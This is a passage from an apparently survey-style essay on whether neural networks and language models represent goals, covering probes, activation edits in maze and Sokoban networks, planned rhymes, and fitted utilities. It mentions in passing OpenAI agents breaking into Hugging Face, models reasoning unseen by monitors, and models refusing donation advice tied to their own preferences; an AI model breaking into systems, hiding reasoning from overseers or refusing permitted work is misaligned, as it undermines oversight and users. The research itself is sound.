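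The probes found where the goal square was, but this doesn't show that they found the model's goal, because a model told to avoid that square would need the same information. To find the goal itself, researchers could give the model different instructions for the same grid and look for what changes inside it.

### Separating willingness from ability

When the model does worse on large grids, it may be pursuing the goal less consistently, or it may find the route harder to work out. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) addresses this by comparing each model's performance with what its abilities should allow. Suppose a task has three steps, and a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time when tested on it separately. If it used the same abilities on the whole task, it should succeed about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If it succeeds only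 40 per cent of the time, its ability at the separate steps does not explain the shortfall.

According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in this sense differs measurably from performance and generalises across tasks. That consistency is some reason to treat it as a trait of the model. But a shortfall may reflect a limited ability to keep track of several steps at once rather than a lack of willingness.

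Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to classify policies without first naming a goal. They generated policies in three ways:

- They picked a policy at random.
- They gave random rewards to the states or moves of a small world and found a nearly optimal policy for those rewards.
- They did the same but gave real rewards to only some of the states or moves, so that a good policy would often have to look far ahead.

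A policy's goal-directedness is then the probability of getting that policy by a more goal-directed method divided by the probability of getting it by a less goal-directed one. Xu and Rivera estimated this ratio with a classifier. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier gives a policy a 0.8 probability of coming from the more goal-directed one, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

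One test of the idea used 10,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions, in which an agent could always stay put. The most useful clue to whether a policy was goal-directed was whether it chose to stay put, which goal-directed policies did less often. This makes sense for an agent that has somewhere better to go, but a guard whose goal is to remain at a post could look aimless by this measure.

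Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. One copy learned from a single random token (a word or word fragment) in each text, and another learned from every token. A classifier trained on the activations of these copies could also rank models trained on a different set of maths problems, and it correctly placed a model that learned from ten tokens per text in between. This difference in training therefore leaves a recognisable trace inside a model. It is much less clear that the trace is related to goals, since learning from fewer tokens does not obviously make a model more directed towards distant outcomes.

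### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two. Using three distances, including the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, they predicted its choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". They concluded that the network has more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

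A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were highest where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of decision changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

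They also tried a smaller edit, setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. To measure how well the edits worked, they took 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, aimed the network at each square in turn, and averaged the probability of each move on the direct path there. The average was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. At 0.647 per move, the network would follow a ten-move direct path only about 1 per cent of the time, though it might still reach the square by another route. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked less well on squares far from the path to the top right corner.

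Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, and the edits show that the network uses them. But each edit has the same effect as moving the cheese, which in the maze planner could correspond to changing the map and leaving the target alone. The network might still be heading for cheese but represent it in the wrong place. Changing the goal would make the network head for a different kind of object wherever that object was, and editing a location cannot show whether the network could do that.

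### Plans in Sokoban-playing networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error on 8 × 8 boards. Its designers gave it no model of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

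Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan that could be drawn on the board as arrows. The arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a short route appeared first but turned out to be blocked, and a longer one replaced it. When they made the player stand still for the first five steps, the arrows predicted the player's later moves more accurately as the network kept computing.

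They then tested whether the network followed the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They used the patterns the probes had learned to edit the activations, removing the short route from the plan and adding the first step of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random patterns. The table gives the success rates.

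| Layer edited | Player's route: learned pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: learned pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is stronger evidence than the maze edits provide. The probes were trained on ordinary levels, yet the patterns also worked in levels that Bush and colleagues built for the test. A small edit to the plan also affected what the network did for the rest of the level.

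In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a similar network plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold parts of the plan directly, so reading them doesn't require a probe. A high activation in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Suppose a box is four squares to the left of a target. The network first marks squares near the box and near the target, and its weights then gradually extend both marks until they join. A wall produces a negative value that travels back along a route and erases it. If two good routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

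Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing it in the other 37 lowered the share by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues also used what they had learned to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when they made the weights that extend plans 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other separately trained networks.

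Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that runs a search of its own. It clearly does something very like searching, but it is more doubtful that it represents an objective, as the definition also requires. Nothing in it corresponds to the planner's stored 3. It looks for routes to the targets because its weights start new routes there, and giving it another kind of goal would probably require changing those weights. Its preference for short routes is even less explicit. It lost 0.1 points per step in training, but the channels do not record how long a route is. The network favours short routes because their two ends usually meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The plan is therefore an inner state in the full sense, while much of the goal lies in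 how the network builds plans.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses the rhyme for a couplet's second line before writing that line, rather than improvising until the last word and then finding a rhyme. It does this even though it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line that compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit.

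To see how the model arrived at "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable copy of parts of the model, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They also helped produce the word "like", which leads up to "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the original model's "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break and added one for "green", which made the model more likely to end the line with "green". The same edit had no effect at any other point in the line. They also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70 per cent of the resulting lines ended with the corresponding word. The model usually rewrote the rest of the line to fit. For example, adding the "green" feature in a poem about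 moonlight produced a line about a meadow.

A planned rhyme fits the inner-state account unusually well. It represents a word the model has not written yet, it influences the words leading up to that word, and researchers can replace it without damaging the model's ability to write. As a goal, it lasts for only one line and serves the larger aim of finishing the poem. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some of the planned words.

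Later studies of other language models differ on how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which it chooses earlier words to fit the later one. For example, a model that will answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. The study used 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions, and found evidence of planning in a wide range of models.

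*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a more limited result for the Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, changing features for the rhyme at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme they went on to use and the words in between. But when the researchers kept those new words and stopped intervening, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. If the words had been leading up to the new rhyme, the models should have continued to it more often. These models therefore seem to plan forward, by choosing a rhyme in advance, but do little backward planning, which would mean choosing earlier words to lead up to that rhyme.

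### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe may succeed because it computes the answer itself, or because it reads information that the network doesn't use. A powerful enough probe could work out a route from the position of the walls. Bush and colleagues tested for this by training the same kind of probe on the board instead of the network's activations, and it did far worse. Arghal and colleagues tried probes of different sizes. If the probes were solving the grid themselves, the largest should have consistently done best, but it did not.

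It is harder to rule out that a network holds information it doesn't use. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for this with rhyming couplets in three families of language models. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced those activations to see whether the models depended on them, only Gemma-3-27B did. The others seemed to refer back to the rhyme word in the first line as they wrote.

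This does not necessarily contradict the studies that changed rhymes by adding a pattern at the line break. A strong enough pattern can make a model respond to a signal that normally has no effect on it. Replacing activations with others that occur naturally is a better way to test what the model normally uses. Adding a pattern better tests what could control it.

Arghal and colleagues also tried replacing activations. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the model or the goal was in different places, so that no move was right in both. They ran the model on one grid with some activations from the other. Replacing activations in a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid's symbols or just before the model answered.

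The 456 failures weaken the case that the probes had found what guides the model's moves. The model still clearly uses the goal's location, since it usually reaches the goal. That information may be in several layers at once, so that the unedited layers make up for an edited one. The successful edits provide little evidence either, because replacing every activation at the symbols for the grid is close to giving the model the other grid as input.

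The Sokoban networks allow a more direct comparison, because Taufeeque and colleagues knew which channels held the plan. Editing the channels for the player's movements redirected the network 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on a probe for the same movements. For the boxes, the difference was small, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. The probes had given some weight to channels that merely tended to be active at the same time as the plan. A probe can also miss information that is present, as Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers probably did.

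### How far the methods have come by late 2026

Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of a network that plays a single game. Explaining a large language model this way is far harder. Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe.

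Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. METR relied partly on written reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and such evidence may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

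Methods that translate activations into words have made more progress. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. But concepts alone do not reveal a goal, as Chalmers warned, so researchers still have to change the activations and see what the model does. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to help monitor its models in use, although its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

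## Whether utilities fitted to language models predict what they do

Researchers can also study a language model's goals without examining its internals, by asking it to choose between outcomes and fitting a utility function to its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". Later studies have tested whether such utilities predict anything beyond more choices of the same kind.

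### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Since the order can affect the answer, they asked about each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

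They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a mean value plus random noise. It describes each choice as if the language model drew a value for both outcomes and picked the higher one. For outcomes *x* and *y* with means μ and variances σ²:

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its middle.

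Suppose AI property rights have a mean utility of 1, the parrot has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 1 and the square root of the summed variances is also 1, so the language model should choose property rights over the parrot Φ(1) = 84 per cent of the time. If a third outcome, such as a free pencil, has a mean of −1 and the same variance, the model should choose property rights over it Φ(2) = 98 per cent of the time. In practice, researchers start with the model's choices and search for the means and variances that make those choices most probable. They can leave the choices between property rights and the pencil out of the fit, then use them to check the prediction.

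The distances between these utilities come from how often the model changes its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from choices between gambles. If the model never changed its answer, its answers would show only how it ranks the outcomes.

The triviality problem is that some utility function fits any behaviour, but the Thurstonian model could have failed to fit a language model's choices. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the model has to predict the choices between all of them from only 1,000 numbers. It also can't fit a language model that usually picks property rights over the parrot, the parrot over the pencil, and the pencil over property rights. If the fit is good, the utilities are a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

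Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved with scale, which they mostly measured by a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter would. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes.

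Some of the utilities were disturbing. In those fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one Japanese life was worth about as much as ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions with free-form answers, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But naming a painting to save from a hypothetical fire is still only stating a preference. The result supports using utility to summarise what models say they would choose, but it doesn't show whether a model computes anything like it.

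### Making an outcome better in seven steps

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder. For a recession, the steps would run from the most severe to the mildest. They used GPT-5.5 to check that the order was clear, and kept 100 ladders.

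Each step on a ladder was compared 20 times with each of the same 30 outcomes. For each ladder and comparison outcome, the win rates of the seven steps form a curve. Ajayi and colleagues counted a curve as consistent if it never fell. A curve of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fails because the fifth step wins slightly less often than the fourth, even though it is better.

| Model | Consistent curves, reasoning off | Consistent curves, reasoning on |
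|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Among the three GPT-5.4 models, the larger ones did not consistently score higher. Mini scored highest with reasoning on or off, and Nano with reasoning beat the standard model without it. Reasoning raised the scores of all three but lowered GLM-4.5's. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. Three models from one family are too few to establish this or to show that scale never helps.

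When Ajayi and colleagues had models choose directly between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time on average. So a model could prefer a mild recession to a moderate one, yet choose the mild one less often than the moderate one when each was paired with the same third outcome.

A curve fails this measure if it dips even slightly at any point, and seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times. But a flat curve passes, so a model that always picks the comparison outcome counts as consistent. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but notably flat curves. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, with Nano falling from 86.1 to 76.8 per cent. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models ignoring the steps more consistently.

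The steps still helped a lot in predicting the language model's choices. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple model to 80 per cent of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. They then compared trials in which the language model chose the ladder outcome with trials in which it did not. The fitted model gave the ladder outcome a higher probability in the first kind of trial about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when they shuffled the steps.

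A fitted utility is a good rough summary, even though it misses many small reversals. The reversals are harder to reconcile with the idea that utility is a quantity inside the model. If a model assigned each outcome one number and picked the outcome with the larger number, improving an outcome should never make it lose more often to the same alternative, except through noise. The failures were concentrated in certain subjects. Averaged over the models with reasoning on, 89 per cent of curves were consistent for outcomes about life and species, but only 39 per cent for those about personal freedom. The number a model assigns to an outcome may depend on the alternative, or the model may not assign such numbers at all.

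### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for something they want, as people often do. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models' choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model on every topic.

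They then told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. For example, a model might write an essay about bike lanes after reading that the sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas if its essay won. The models also wrote abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Three language models judged each pair of texts without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

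| Comparison | Share of wins for the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Direct request for effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

A score of 50 per cent would mean that the offer made no difference. Offering the preferred outcome produced reliably better work in none of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, while asking for effort did so in 25. Models asked to try harder also wrote longer texts with more unusual words.

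Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Asking for effort improved the models' work, so the models were not already doing their best. Offering a preferred outcome did not improve it, even when compared with the same baseline prompt. Widening the gap in utility between the two offers made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

The interval allows a small effect of up to about 54 per cent. But if the utilities measured something that motivates these models in general, it is hard to see why the prospect of saving 1,000 lives would affect them so much less than a sentence asking them to try.

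### Advice, refusals and test scores

Fitted preferences predict some other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) took 72 entities that a person might donate to and asked five leading models which they preferred in every possible pair. In separate conversations, they asked the same models which of the two a user should give money to. The rankings from the two questions were almost the same, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When a user wanted to divide $100,000, the models recommended larger amounts for the entities they preferred.

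Without being told to act on their preferences, all five models also refused more often to give donation advice when the choice involved entities they preferred less, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

The advice is weaker evidence than the high correlations suggest, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both from the same associations with a name. Refusals are better evidence that the preferences have wider effects, because refusing is a different kind of behaviour. But a controversial entity might attract both refusals and low rankings without either causing the other. Slama and colleagues note that they found correlations but did not establish causes.

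They also tested whether models try harder for entities they prefer, by telling each model that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no reliable difference. The clearest improvement in accuracy was from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. On longer tasks that required tools, they found no effect, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

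*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, reports that even a strongly worded request for effort did not raise models' scores on standard science, maths and coding tests, where they apparently do their best by default. If the same is true of the tasks that Slama and colleagues used, a motive to try harder could not have raised the models' scores. The writing tasks don't have this problem, so their null result is more informative.

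### Do the models have preferences at all?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices between pairs of outcomes do not reveal desires of the kind that motivate people and animals. In the post, Ackerman also suggests that we should assume language models have no desires until someone finds evidence that they do. This is reasonable if a desire has to affect how hard something works, but that is a demanding condition for a preference. Many people prefer saving more lives to saving fewer, and vote accordingly, but would not write a better essay if a sponsor promised to save lives.

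Training may also make a model's effort independent of its preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest that developers train models so strongly to be helpful that the models work equally well whoever benefits. Preferences might then show only when the task gives the model a choice, such as when a user asks where to donate. Another explanation they offer is that the rankings are associations learned from text, which are consistent but too shallow to affect much else.

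The models may also not have believed the offers. One commenter on the post objected that a model can probably tell the competition is fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful offers, such as funding for bioweapons, appeared in the same kind of prompt and did make the work worse. The models' written reasoning also showed suspicion much less often than belief.

The reply is only partly convincing. The harmful offers show that the models responded to the sponsor, but a model trained to avoid anything about bioweapons might write worse after reading about them even if it thought the sponsor was invented. The models' written reasoning is better evidence, though it may be incomplete. Another commenter suggested a more realistic setting, in which a student needs help to pass a course that leads to a career in saving pandas. Ackerman pointed out that it is hard to make a task realistic without hinting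 at how the model should behave.

The best explanation of the results so far is that language models have preferences only in some contexts. This would explain why fitted utilities predict their choices and advice so well but not the quality of their writing. Disbelief may explain part of the null result on writing quality, but it would not explain why refusals follow the rankings. If preferences are limited in this way, a fitted utility is a useful summary of one kind of decision, and researchers would have to test it before using it for other kinds.

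### Newer models in social dilemmas

Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available, because of the cost. A later study, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), used newer but small models: Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Muse Glimmer. The models played three games in which a player's own interest can conflict with other goals: contributing to a shared fund, contributing enough to avoid a possible loss, and drawing on a resource that can collapse. Most of the models had instructions to care about particular things, such as equality or the environment.

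Abels and colleagues described each player by a utility function, which can be written, apart from a constant, as:

utility = *m* × [(1 − *a*) × own earnings + *a* × partner's earnings] − *q* × gap in earnings + *e* × environmental benefit

Suppose each token a player puts into the shared fund returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.6 to the partner. Contributing a token leaves the player 0.4 tokens worse off and the partner 0.6 better off. If we ignore the last two terms, the change in utility is *m* × [(1 − *a*) × (−0.4) + *a* × 0.6], or *m* × (*a* − 0.4). A player with this utility function contributes if *a* is above 0.4.

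A player who keeps the tokens may be selfish, or may just fail to think ahead to later rounds. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem of separating goals from errors. Abels and colleagues assume that only certain kinds of error are possible, such as planning only one round ahead, repeating the last move or occasionally choosing at random, and then estimate the errors and the preferences together.

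They also gave the models 15 tests of preference, adapted from behavioural economics or designed for the study, in which the model makes a choice without playing against anyone. Preferences fitted to these tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others. This supports the view that preferences carry over between similar contexts, so the poor predictions from the tests do not show that the models have no stable preferences. The choice of test also matters, because two reasonable ways of measuring the same model's utility can give different answers.

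### Looking for the utility inside

These behavioural tests cannot show whether a utility is a quantity in the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict utilities from a model's activations, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. As with plans and rhymes, testing whether a model uses this information requires changing the activations.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let two models choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a probe to predict these utilities from the activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

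In Gemma, they then took the pattern the probe had learned, added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The model chose a given task about 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, depending on the direction of the change. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. This is the best evidence among these studies that a fitted utility can correspond to something a model uses when it chooses.

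The quantity also changed with the character the model was playing. By default, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of the same text could reflect the wording but not Gemma's preferences, and its order did not reverse. The pattern learned from the default character could also steer the other characters' choices. A utility fitted to a model's ordinary answers may therefore describe only its default character, although different characters seem to share some of the mechanism for choosing.

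The steering experiment did not work in Qwen, although the probe was more accurate there. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture, which sends each piece of text through only some parts of the network, may respond differently to this kind of edit. Researchers can therefore read the utility from Qwen's activations but have not yet shown that it guides the model's choices.
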